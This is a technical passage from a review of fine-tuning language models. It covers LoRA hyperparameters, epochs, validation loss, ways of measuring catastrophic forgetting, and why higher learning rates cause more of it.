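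Both sweeps used the usual start and α = 32, so these settings don't explain the gap between 10 and 33. One cause is that O'Neill and colleagues tested rates spaced about a factor of three apart, so the ratio between two of them could be roughly 10, 33 or 100 but nothing in between. The loss was also nearly flat around the best rates. When they fitted the formula, many combinations of C and M did almost equally well, and they regard the multiplier as poorly determined.

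Run length probably contributes too. While B is close to zero, changes to A have almost no effect, so LoRA learns slowly at first and speeds up as B grows. A short run spends more of its time in that slow phase, so it benefits from a higher rate. Thinking Machines estimated, on informal evidence, that the ratio is about 15 for runs of under roughly 100 steps. O'Neill and colleagues' runs in the comparison with full fine-tuning had about 80 or 310 steps.

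Differences in the data may explain the rest of the gap. O'Neill and colleagues' four tasks are narrow, and 5,000 examples is about half a per cent of the size of Tülu 3. Across their tasks, the best learning rate rose with the number of response tokens, and it rose faster for full fine-tuning than for LoRA. By their estimates, ten times as many tokens would reduce the ratio of LoRA's best rate to full fine-tuning's by a factor of about 1.7. A hundred times as many would reduce it from 33 to about 11, close to Thinking Machines' figure. This extrapolates far beyond the data, and the four tasks differ in more than length, but it suggests that the two results may be compatible.

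A learning rate of 10⁻³ is a reasonable first choice for a few hundred steps on a narrow task with the usual LoRA setup. For a long run on varied instructions, the evidence better supports ten times a good full fine-tuning rate, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴. Trying one rate on each side of the first choice takes two more runs and guards against most of these uncertainties.

### Batch size

A larger batch makes each step more reliable but leaves fewer steps per epoch. In O'Neill and colleagues' runs, smaller batches reached a lower loss after one epoch, and the time for an epoch varied by only about 10% across batch sizes, so there was little reason to use a large batch. Memory also limited the batch size.

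Evidence is mixed on whether a larger batch needs a higher learning rate. In Lee and colleagues' table, the best rate rises about fivefold as the batch grows from 16 to 128. O'Neill and colleagues found almost no change. Each doubling of the batch raised the best rate by about 17% for the smaller Qwen3 models and did not raise it for Llama. The coarse steps in O'Neill and colleagues' sweep don't fully explain the difference, because the best rate in Lee and colleagues' table rose about threefold between batches of 16 and 64. The difference may come from the length of the runs or from comparing loss in one study and accuracy in the other. A developer who changes the batch size should test the learning rate again instead of relying on a rule.

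Changing the batch size can't make up for a bad learning rate. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, Lee and colleagues' best result with ordinary LoRA across the three batch sizes was 11.2%. With the rate tuned, all three reached at least 20%. So it makes sense to fix a small or medium batch size and use the available runs to tune the learning rate.

LoRA may also handle large batches worse than full fine-tuning. On 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines found that LoRA fell further behind full fine-tuning as the batch grew, and that a higher rank did not help. This is probably because a product of two matrices is harder to train than a single matrix. Both methods did best with small batches, so the problem mainly affects developers who need large batches to use many processors efficiently.

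### Constant and cosine schedules

Most projects change the learning rate during a run. A typical schedule raises it from zero over the first few steps, called the warm-up, and then lowers it gradually. The warm-up avoids large steps before the optimiser has gathered reliable statistics on the gradients. In a cosine schedule that ends at zero, the rate at step t of T is

η(t) = ½ η_peak [1 + cos(πt/T)]

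A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again at the end. Kojic and colleagues used one that ended at a tenth of the peak rate. The Jais team lowered the rate linearly to the same fraction. The Motif 3 developers kept the rate constant for most of the run, then used a cosine decay to lower it to a twentieth of its starting value.

O'Neill and colleagues compared cosine and constant schedules using LoRA on Qwen3 8B, with two of their tasks and three batch sizes.

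| Peak learning rate | Result |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | Constant better in all six cases, by 0.018 nats on average |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Almost equal |
| 10⁻³ | Cosine better in all six cases, by 0.045 nats on average |
| 3 × 10⁻³ | Cosine better by about 2 nats, with the constant runs becoming unstable |

The average rate in a cosine schedule is about half the peak, so a constant schedule with the same peak has about twice the average rate. That helps when the peak is too low and hurts when it is too high. The small steps at the end of a cosine run also let the weights settle. At 3 × 10⁻³, the constant runs often looked reasonable halfway through but finished with a loss 1.7 to 5.0 nats above their lowest. Since nobody knows the ideal rate in advance, a decaying schedule is safer. A rate tuned for one schedule needs to be retested before it is used with another.

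### Rank, scale and placement in LoRA

Thinking Machines tried LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. High-rank adapters learned at the same pace as full fine-tuning, while low-rank ones kept up at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. The best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. It changed so little because LoRA's formula divides by the rank r, which makes the adapter's total change an average over r parts instead of a sum.

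O'Neill and colleagues tested ranks from 8 to 128 on two of their tasks with Qwen3 4B and 8B, using a learning rate of 10⁻³ and α = 32. The loss at rank 8 was 0.006 to 0.010 nats higher than at rank 64, and at rank 32 it was at most 0.003 nats higher. Rank 128 lowered the loss compared with rank 64 in three of four cases, but by less than 0.001 nats, and it doubled the number of trained weights. At rank 64, both halving and doubling α raised the loss slightly. Since α also scales the size of the updates, this mostly confirms that the learning rate was about right for α = 32.

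Comparing an adapter's capacity with the size of the dataset gives a rough idea of when its rank is likely to be too low. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and notes that memorising instruction data takes at most about 1 bit per token. On Llama 3.1 8B, an adapter of rank 64 on all layers has about 175 million weights, enough for about 350 million response tokens. O'Neill and colleagues' largest task had 15 million response tokens. By this estimate, even rank 8 had more than enough capacity, yet it did slightly worse, so the estimate is more useful for ruling out ranks that are too low than for choosing among the rest. A general mixture of tens of billions of tokens, like the one for Jais 3, would probably exceed the capacity of an adapter of ordinary rank.

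Where LoRA adapters are placed matters more than small changes in their rank. Each layer of a language model contains attention matrices, which move information between positions in the text, and larger feed-forward matrices, which process each position separately. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices. Thinking Machines found that this worked clearly worse than adapting the feed-forward matrices, even with about the same number of trained weights. On Llama 3.1 8B, feed-forward adapters of rank 128 (about 240 million weights) learned better than attention-only adapters of rank 256 (about 250 million). Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones brought no further gain. The standard advice is now to adapt all layers, and this setting is worth checking early if LoRA performs poorly.

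With good settings, LoRA comes very close to full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets. In O'Neill and colleagues' sweep, full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The average gap in loss was 0.008 nats for the smallest model and 0.003 for the 32-billion-parameter model. When a language model judged the answers, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning or better. Thinking Machines reached the same conclusion for general instruction and reasoning data, except when the dataset was too large for the adapter.

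LoRA uses less memory than full fine-tuning. In principle it also needs only about two thirds of the computation, because it doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights. But O'Neill and colleagues measured almost the same time per step for both methods, so any speedup depends on the software. How well LoRA learns is a separate question from whether it preserves more of the model's earlier abilities.

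### The number of epochs

The Jais team trained for one epoch and Kojic and colleagues for three. A model can see some examples many more times than the number of epochs, because a mixture may contain the same data several times. Most of the sources in the Jais mixture appear once, but a few small sets appear up to about six times.

O'Neill and colleagues trained separate models for 1, 2, 4 and 8 epochs on 5,000 examples. For both 8-billion-weight models, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, validation loss reached its lowest point by about two epochs and then rose. On the harder tasks, it was 40–120% higher after eight epochs. Yet the judged quality of the answers did not get worse, and in some cases it improved. InstructGPT's developers had also found that validation loss could rise without human ratings getting worse.

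The two measures can disagree because loss depends on the model's confidence. Suppose the model's probability for a token in a held-out response drops from 0.1 to 0.01 because it has become very sure of another good token. The loss for that token rises by 2.3 nats, but the answer the model writes may stay the same. Validation loss can therefore rise without the answers getting worse.

The stronger argument for stopping early is that extra epochs can weaken abilities outside the task. O'Neill and colleagues also ran IFEval, the test of following precise instructions, on the same models. In about half of the cases, scores fell as the number of epochs rose, with the largest drops after training on tasks that involve many instructions. With full fine-tuning of Qwen3 8B on the support task, the score fell from 0.78 before training to 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. On tasks where the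 score was already low, it changed little. Across all the cases, fine-tuning at all caused most of the loss, and extra epochs made it worse.

Training on new examples is a better use of computing than repeating old ones. When O'Neill and colleagues used 10,000 examples instead of repeated passes over 5,000, for the same amount of training, validation loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 lowered it by another 5.9%. Even with more data, four epochs were always worse than the best run of one or two. For narrow tasks like these, two epochs is a sensible upper limit unless a test of the model's answers supports a third. The result may not carry over to varied data, where a model takes longer to memorise the examples.

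### When validation loss can rank runs

Developers usually choose a learning rate by validation loss because it takes little compute to measure and is less noisy than scores for the model's answers. O'Neill and colleagues tested this practice by scoring answers from 220 trained models on evaluations they had built with customers. When only the learning rate and batch size varied, and the base model, task and training method stayed the same, models with lower loss usually gave better answers. The rank correlations between loss and score ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that models with lower loss always scored better.

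The relation was weakest for full fine-tuning of Qwen3 8B, where the runs had very similar losses on two of the tasks and the ranking was close to random. Loss is useful for ruling out bad learning rates but is little help in choosing the best of several good ones. The evaluations were also not fully independent of the training, because the responses in the training data had been revised until they passed the same evaluations.

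Comparisons beyond a single recipe are less reliable:

| Runs that differ in | Is validation loss a good way to rank them? |
|---|---|
| Learning rate or batch size | Usually, unless the losses are very close |
| Model family | No. On some tasks, Llama base models had a lower loss than Qwen3 models of similar size but gave worse answers |
| Dataset | No. The choice of dataset explained 56–87% of the variation in final loss, and the rate and batch size at most 7% each |
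| Number of epochs | No. Loss rose after about two epochs while the quality of answers held |

As with perplexity, differences between tokenizers also make losses hard to compare across families.

Even where validation loss ranks answers correctly, it does not measure retention, meaning how much of its earlier performance the model keeps. The loss is an average over held-out examples of the new task, so if none of them involve translation, it will not change when the model gets worse at translation. In the epoch experiment, training on one customer's task lowered scores on each of the other three by 0.05 to 0.44, and the validation loss for the first task would not have shown these drops.

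O'Neill and colleagues found in two comparisons that models with similar losses can differ in how well they follow instructions. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on each task with AdamW and with Muon, choosing the best learning rate for each optimiser by validation loss. The losses differed by at most 0.012 nats and the answers were judged about equally good, but the Muon versions scored 0.09 higher on IFEval on average. Muon's best rate was about a third of AdamW's, so a developer who switches optimiser has to search for the rate again.

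In the other comparison, they trained Qwen3 8B on the support task for eight epochs, once with a decaying learning rate and once with a constant one. The constant rate gave a slightly lower validation loss (0.13 compared with 0.14) but a much lower IFEval score (0.15 compared with 0.39). This was a single pair of runs, but a developer choosing by loss would have picked the model that had lost far more of its ability to follow instructions. Because higher learning rates tend to cause more forgetting, a search for the best rate needs at least one test outside the new data at each rate.

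## Measuring what the model has lost

A test on material outside the fine-tuning data detects forgetting only if it covers the ability the model lost and doesn't hide the decline in an average score. Developers mostly use four measures, which can give conflicting results.

| Measure | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on pretraining-like text | How well the old and new models predict held-out web pages, books and code | Rare facts barely affect the average |
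| Average benchmark accuracy | The share of correct answers | Gains hide losses |
| Question-level counts | Each answer before and after training | Lucky guesses look like knowledge |
| KL divergence | The probabilities both models give to the same text | It measures change, harmful or not |

Loss on ordinary text takes little compute to measure and doesn't require reference answers, but it can barely change even when the damage is serious. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on certain facts, and fine-tuning cuts the model's probability for those tokens from 0.5 to 0.01. The loss on each of them rises by 3.9 nats, but the average rises by only 0.004. A slight shift towards an assistant's style could raise the average much more without any loss of knowledge. *Jais 3* cites a related result from Elhady and colleagues (2025), who adapted models to new languages. They found that leaving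 English out of the training data could weaken a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt, even when perplexity in the new language was similar with and without English.

KL divergence needs no answer key either, and it can detect changes too small to alter any answer. To look for lost behaviour, a developer can sample text from the old model and average over its tokens:

KL(old ‖ new) ≈ mean of [log p_old(token) − log p_new(token)]

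This direction weights each output by how often the old model produced it, so it picks up outputs the new model has stopped giving. But developers want SFT to change behaviour, so a large divergence may simply mean the training worked.

### How an unchanged average hides losses

Suppose a developer asks a model the same 1,000 questions before and after SFT. These numbers are invented.

| Subject | Questions | Right before | Lost | Gained | Right after |
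|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 400 | 300 | 60 | 20 | 260 |
| Mathematics | 600 | 400 | 20 | 60 | 440 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 80 | 80 | 700 |

Accuracy is 70% both times, but the model now gets 80 questions wrong that it used to get right. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) separates the two effects. With L answers lost, G gained and N questions,

change in accuracy = 100 (G − L) / N

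forgetting = 100 L / (number right before)

Forgetting is 11% overall and 20% in history, and nobody could work out either figure from the accuracies alone.

Some gains and losses may come from guessing. If the questions have four options, a model with 70% accuracy may know 600 answers and guess the other 400, getting 100 of them right. If it guessed again on a second run, about 75 of those correct guesses would become wrong and about 75 wrong ones would become right. The 80 losses in the total could therefore be almost entirely due to chance. Chance alone could not explain the history result, because an unchanged model that guesses gains about as many answers as it loses.

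Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the losses due to chance. For accuracies a_before and a_after and k options per question, it is

chance losses = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

In the example, this removes 3 percentage points and leaves 5. The correction is too small if the model guesses on the same questions both times, since it is most likely to get those wrong on the second run. A more direct control is to run the starting model twice and count how many answers change.

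### Question-level losses in released models

Early studies of forgetting in language models mostly compared average scores. The best known is *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Luo and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tuned models with up to 7 billion weights. As Harmon and colleagues summarise it, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by about 10%, and larger models forgot more. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because developers train stronger models on much broader data.

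Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models with their starting points on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives some of their results as percentages of all questions, corrected for guessing.

| Model | Training since the starting point | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | Instruction tuning of a base model | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Instruction tuning of a base model | 10.8 | 11.4 |
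| s1.1 32B | SFT of an assistant on about 1,000 reasoning examples | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | SFT of an assistant on a large set of coding examples | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Intellect-2 32B | Reinforcement learning on a reasoning model | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Harmon and colleagues think Intellect-2 barely differs from its starting model, so its figures give a rough idea of the noise for a strong model. The two instruction-tuned models' losses are well above that noise, although their averages hardly changed. Qwen2.5 14B lost 23.4% and gained 5.1% on tests labelled knowledge, and lost 6.2% and gained 17.8% on mathematics. The knowledge tests also include counting objects and understanding stories, so the loss isn't only of facts. Both instruction-tuned models had also gone through further training after SFT.

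In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar rates on harder problems. They tested 13 released reasoning models, trained with SFT or reinforcement learning, on two mathematics benchmarks and one of graduate-level science. On average, each model lost between 6.1% and 16.0% of the questions. S1.1-3B scored 64.8% on MATH-500 and its starting model scored 65.0%, yet S1.1-3B failed nearly one in six of the problems its starting model had solved. Guessing explains little of this because the answers are free-form. But Li and colleagues took only one answer per question from each model, so a problem that a model solves half the time could easily count as lost.

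They also measured the share of questions that at least one earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) had answered correctly but the final model got wrong. For SFT of Qwen2.5-7B, this was 16.8% on MATH-500 and 56.1% on the science benchmark. The science result is much weaker evidence of forgetting because the questions have four options, so a model guessing at random at each of eight checkpoints would answer 90% of them correctly at least once.

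### Lost knowledge and lost access

A model can get a test question wrong and still have the knowledge needed to answer it. When Harmon and colleagues read individual answers, they found that coding models often put their answers inside Python code or gave a number where the test required a letter, and the test marked these as wrong.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that many drops in performance occur even though the model retains the underlying knowledge. In experiments with synthetic data, they found that the first training steps on a new task can disrupt "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to an earlier task. Brief training on a few old examples can restore the performance.

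In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two sets of biographies of invented people, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new people whose details overlapped only with set B. Recall of set A collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly declined. The new data didn't contain set A, so the recovered facts must have survived the collapse. When the new people's details overlapped with both sets, recall of both declined slowly from the start.

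Palit and colleagues explain this with a simplified memory in which the model looks up each fact by a key

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

where μ is common to all facts, e is specific to one fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Training on new facts moves the internal state for every old fact by roughly −α times the average error on the new facts. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, the old states shift together towards that part, and the model stops giving answers from elsewhere. Most of the hidden facts still rank their correct answer first among the answers in their own part. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared shift gets in their way too, and further training reverses it. Changes specific to each old fact keep building up, and they cause the lasting loss.

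Retraining can show whether knowledge is hidden or erased only if the developer keeps the test questions out of the retraining data, because otherwise the model may just learn the answers again. If the model recovers facts that the retraining examples don't contain, those facts were still in its weights. Skills are harder to test because a few examples can teach part of a skill, so the developer should also give the same retraining to a model that never had the skill, for comparison. A failure to recover doesn't prove that the knowledge was erased, since longer or different training might have worked. People who use the model without retraining it get wrong answers whether the knowledge is hidden or erased.

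### Loops, variety and confidence

Accuracy tests with short answers can't detect repetition loops, in which a model repeats the same text until it runs out of space. The Jais team counted a loop when a passage appeared at least four times in a row and the repeats covered at least 60 characters. It tested each model on 3,061 prompts at three temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token), allowing up to 22,000 tokens per answer. After SFT, the models looped in 13.8% of answers on average, ranging from 5.4% for the largest model to 31.1% for the smallest. The 7-billion-weight model looped in 18.8% of answers at the lowest temperature and 7.7% at the highest.

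To stop the loops, the team found the token at which each one began and trained the model to prefer other tokens to which it already assigned a reasonable probability. This short stage, called final token preference optimization, cut the average loop rate to 1.2%, and reinforcement learning then reduced it to 0.6%. It also raised the 7-billion-weight model's average on Arabic benchmarks by about two points.

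A model can also give good answers that are too much alike. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers per prompt from versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. SFT on reasoning traces from two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's variety. The Instruct version, which had gone through a second round of SFT on broader data, was 38% less varied than the base model. Some of this loss is welcome because the lost answers were wrong. When only correct answers were counted, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% on a coding test. In creative writing, the finished assistants beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, but their stories were 63% less varied.

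SFT is not always the main cause of lost variety. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that in two earlier OLMo models, direct preference optimisation, a common form of preference training, reduced variety much more than SFT did. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that released assistants write much less varied stories than their base models, and that larger assistants are generally less varied. However, it compares only finished models, so it can't separate the effect of SFT from that of later training.

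SFT can even correct a lack of variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare the chance that two answers to the same prompt match in the model (probabilities q) and in the target population (probabilities p):

R = Σ q² / Σ p²

A value above 1 means the model's answers are too uniform. On opinion surveys, three of the four assistants tested started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and after training on enough survey responses, all four came close to 1. On programming problems, some started below 1 and others above, and SFT moved both groups towards 1. SFT therefore seems to bring the variety of a model's answers closer to that of its training data, which would explain why data from two teachers had such a large effect on Olmo 3.

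Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To measure this, a developer sorts N answers into groups by confidence, with n_b answers in group b, and computes

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

Suppose the model's accuracy stays at 70% while its confidence in every answer rises from 72% to 90%. Its calibration error grows from 2 to 20 points, but an accuracy test shows no change. Training repeatedly on the same examples could cause this, which would fit the rise in validation loss that O'Neill and colleagues saw after two epochs.

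### Reasoning that breaks under later training

Some damage appears only after further training. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. The base model already solved 94.7% of the test problems when made to reason first, so the training mainly taught it to reason unprompted. Sheikh gave every adapter the same number of updates but varied how often each solution was repeated, then trained each adapter further on data unrelated to mathematics. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, when the model is made to reason first.

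| Reasoning examples | Before later training | One epoch of ordinary instructions | 20 updates on instructions at triple the learning rate | 20 updates on puzzles with bare answers at triple the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 579 solutions, about eight times each | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| The same 579 problems about eight times, with a new solution each time | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |

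The third adapter was trained on the same few problems as the first without harm, so the damage must come from repeating the solutions. The damage recurred in new runs and in two other models, but its size varied. In the instruction test at triple the learning rate, the repeated-solution adapter lost 12.6 to 61.1 points more than the once-trained one, depending on the run. On multiplication in base 7, a skill the base model lacked, repetition mainly reduced how much the model learned.

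The way LoRA works may explain part of the damage. One update changes the product BA by about

(ΔB)A + B(ΔA)

so larger matrices lead to larger changes in the weights. Repetition had roughly doubled the size of B, and later updates moved the weights 1.6 times as far as in the once-trained model. When Sheikh merged the adapter into the base weights and started a new one, the epoch of ordinary instructions did no harm. The harsher instruction test still cost the repeated-solution model 9.4 points more than the once-trained one, so the size of the adapter isn't the whole cause.

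KL divergence from the base model was 0.111 nats per token for the repeated-solution adapter and almost zero for the other two, so measuring it would have revealed the problem in advance. But another adapter, trained once on less random solutions, diverged about three quarters as much and stayed robust.

The model had also kept its mathematical ability. Five updates of reasoning training on new problems closed 98% of the gap left by the instruction test. Because that training could have taught the model some mathematics, Sheikh repeated the experiment with reasoning about general chat requests, and 20 updates again closed 98% of the gap. Prompting the model by adding "Wait" whenever it stopped too early recovered only 41% of the loss, so a developer who had tried only prompts might have concluded that the ability was gone.

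### A minimum set of tests

The tests need to cover more than knowledge and instruction following. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) compared a Qwen model with 80 billion weights before and after training on legal data. The model's scores rose by 0.4% on a knowledge test and 0.7% on IFEval, but fell by 16.4% on multilingual tests. The following set is a reasonable minimum to run on both the starting model and the fine-tuned one. A fuller suite, such as the nine-category one from Joshi and colleagues, would detect more losses.

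| Test | What to compare |
|---|---|
| At least 1,000 knowledge questions across many subjects | Answers lost and gained in each subject, and the changes between two runs of the starting model |
| Mathematics, code and precise instructions, scored by a program | Answers lost and gained |
| Languages missing from the new data | Accuracy in each language |
| Several hundred prompts with room for long answers, at low and normal temperatures | Loop rate and length |
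| Open-ended prompts with 16 answers each | Variety among the acceptable answers |
| Questions with known answers and a measure of confidence | Calibration error |
| Harmful and harmless requests | Safety behaviour |
| A short run of ordinary instruction training, if anyone will train the model further | Scores after that run |

A measured loss of 8% has a margin of error of about 1.7 points with 1,000 questions and more than 5 points with 100. Loss on ordinary text and KL divergence take little enough compute to measure at every checkpoint, and a sudden change in either is a good reason to run the full set.

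The base model and the fine-tuned model should get the same questions, but a base model may need a few examples in its prompt to show the answer format. Without these examples, Harmon and colleagues' base models for coding seemed to have forgotten far more than they actually had. If a score drops, the developer should read some of the failed answers before deciding what the model has lost.

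## Why larger learning rates cause more forgetting

A larger learning rate moves the weights farther at each step but fits the new data in fewer steps, so a developer might hope to use a high rate and stop sooner. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) tested this idea by comparing models that had reached the same SFT loss at different rates. The experiments used four base models with about a billion weights each, OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Gemma 3 and Hubble. The models trained on the chosen responses from Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations in which people picked the better of two responses. Each run kept its learning rate constant after a short warm-up and continued until the model overfitted. During each run, the researchers tracked the model's average score on six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense.

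All four models got worse at these tests. At any given training loss, the models with higher learning rates had lower scores, so stopping sooner did not prevent the extra forgetting. Models of the same size that fitted the new data equally well forgot different amounts, so limited capacity can't be the whole explanation. With the Tülu 3 data, most of the forgetting happened early and the scores then stayed nearly flat. The comparison uses loss on the training data, so it doesn't show which rate produces the best assistant.

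### How far the features drift

To find out what the learning rate changes inside a model, Rofin and colleagues compared its activations before and after fine-tuning. The activations at one layer vary mostly along a limited number of directions. The researchers took the k directions with the most variation in the base model and the k with the most variation in the fine-tuned model, then measured the angle between the two sets:

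mean principal angle = (1/k) Σᵢ arccos(σᵢ)

The numbers σ₁ to σₖ are the cosines of the angles between best-matching pairs of directions, one from each set. Suppose k is 2, one pair matches exactly and the other is 30 degrees apart. The cosines are then 1 and 0.87, and the mean principal angle is 15 degrees. A mean angle of zero means the main directions still span the same space. At the same training loss, models trained with higher learning rates had larger angles, so their internal features had drifted farther from the base model's.

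Most of this difference arose early in training, so Rofin and colleagues examined each of the first 100 steps, evaluating the model at several points on the line between the old weights and the new ones. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance along the line, while the loss fell quickly at first and then levelled off. A long step therefore causes more drift per unit of improvement than a short one.

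In an invented example, the loss is again ½λw², the curvature λ is 10, and the weight starts at a distance of 1 from the minimum, so the starting loss is 5. The table shows the effect of a single step at different learning rates.

| Learning rate | Distance moved | Fall in loss | Distance per unit of fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 1.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 3.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 5.00 | 0.20 |
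| 0.15 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 0.40 |

The step at a learning rate of 0.15 moves the weight past the minimum to −0.5, where the loss is 1.25. Three steps at 0.02 move it to 0.51, short of the minimum, where the loss is almost the same, at 1.31. The three small steps cover a total distance of 0.49, about a third of the distance the large step covers. If distance stands for feature drift, the large step causes about three times as much drift for almost the same loss.

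The gap in this example comes entirely from overshooting. In a flatter direction, where even the large step stops short of the minimum, small and large steps would cover the same total distance to reach the same loss. A real model has both sharp and flat directions, so the unnecessary damage from a high learning rate should be greatest where the loss curves most sharply.

Rofin and colleagues found a similar effect in a toy network with 100 features. The "pretrained" network used features 23 to 66, and the new task needed features 0 to 45. With small steps, the network fitted the new task and stayed close to its pretrained features. With large steps, it fitted the task equally well but lost much of what it had stored in features 46 to 66, which only pretraining had used.

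### Low rates on specialised tasks

A lower rate is useful only if the model still learns the new task. Lin, Wang and colleagues tested this on finished assistants with 3 or 4 billion weights (*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, 2025). One of their datasets, MedCalc, has about 10,000 training examples, each with a short patient note, a question such as the patient's score on a clinical scale, and a worked answer. For each run, they picked the checkpoint that did best on the medical task, then measured its average score on school mathematics, coding and following precise instructions. The table shows the results in per cent.

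| Starting model | Medical task, rate 10⁻⁶ | Medical task, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | General tests, rate 10⁻⁶ | General tests, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

On average, the higher rate raised scores on the medical task by 2.4 points and lowered scores on the general tests by 31 points. Both rates are well below 3 × 10⁻⁵, which gave the lowest validation loss in O'Neill and colleagues' full fine-tuning runs, so a developer who chooses the rate by task loss alone could end up far above the range that preserves general ability. Lin and colleagues point out that many earlier studies that reported severe forgetting used rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁵, which matters for comparisons between SFT and on-policy training.

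The task in their second dataset, ESCI, is to classify how well a product matches a shopping query. When the training responses included reasoning, low learning rates again gave the best balance. When the responses contained only the label, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked about as well as 10⁻⁶.

Lin and colleagues explain both results with a theoretical bound. Let Δ be the improvement in loss that the developer wants on the new task, and let h be the size of each step, measured by how much it changes the model's probabilities. Under their assumptions,

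rise in general loss ≤ k₁Δ + k₂Δ²h

where k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. A lower learning rate makes h smaller and so lowers the second term, but the first term stays however small the steps are. A related result gives the largest step that keeps forgetting below a chosen limit ε. It is proportional to ε/√m, where m is the average number of hard tokens in a response, meaning tokens to which the model gives a low probability. By this formula, responses with a quarter as many hard tokens allow steps twice as large, which fits the result for responses with only a label.

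The bound is only an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee that a lower rate will cause less forgetting in a given run. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a case where a lower rate caused more. After one epoch on reasoning data, Qwen3-14B-Base's score on IFEval, the test of precise instructions, fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, but to 40.5% at 10⁻⁵. The model trained at the lower rate had also learned less, scoring 28.7% on a mathematics competition, compared with 44.3% for the model trained at the higher rate. A second epoch at the lower rate raised the mathematics score to 39.0%, but IFEval rose only to 41.6%.

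These runs stopped at different losses, so they don't directly contradict Rofin and colleagues' result. One possible explanation is that scores dip early in training and partly recover later, as recall did in Palit and colleagues' experiment with biographies, and that the low-rate runs ended during the dip. A developer who lowers the rate should therefore still test general abilities, especially if the run is short.

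### Giving hard tokens less weight

The constants in Lin and colleagues' bound depend mostly on how strongly training changes the probabilities of hard tokens. In the medical data, these tokens are rare. The models already gave most of the response tokens a probability near 1, while the hard ones tended to appear early in a response or around specialised facts, such as the number used to convert a dose from one unit to another. Lin and colleagues' method, token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR), reduces the influence of these tokens by multiplying the loss of each token by

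w = p^(1/τ)

where p is the probability the model currently gives the token. The constant τ controls how steeply the weight falls as p gets smaller. The formula comes from choosing weights that favour tokens with a low loss, with a penalty for concentrating on only a few of them. In practice, TALR also sets a minimum weight, so no token drops out completely, and it takes τ from the typical loss in each batch.

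In the earlier translation example, the model gave "Le", "petit" and "chien" probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. If we set τ to 0.69, the median of the three losses, and ignore the minimum weight, the tokens get weights of 0.37, 0.04 and 0.72. Ordinary SFT pushes up the score of "petit" hardest, with a strength of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for "Le" and 0.2 for "chien". Under TALR, the strengths become 0.18 for "Le", 0.03 for "petit" and 0.14 for "chien". TALR recalculates the weights at every step, so a hard token's weight rises as the model gets better at predicting it.

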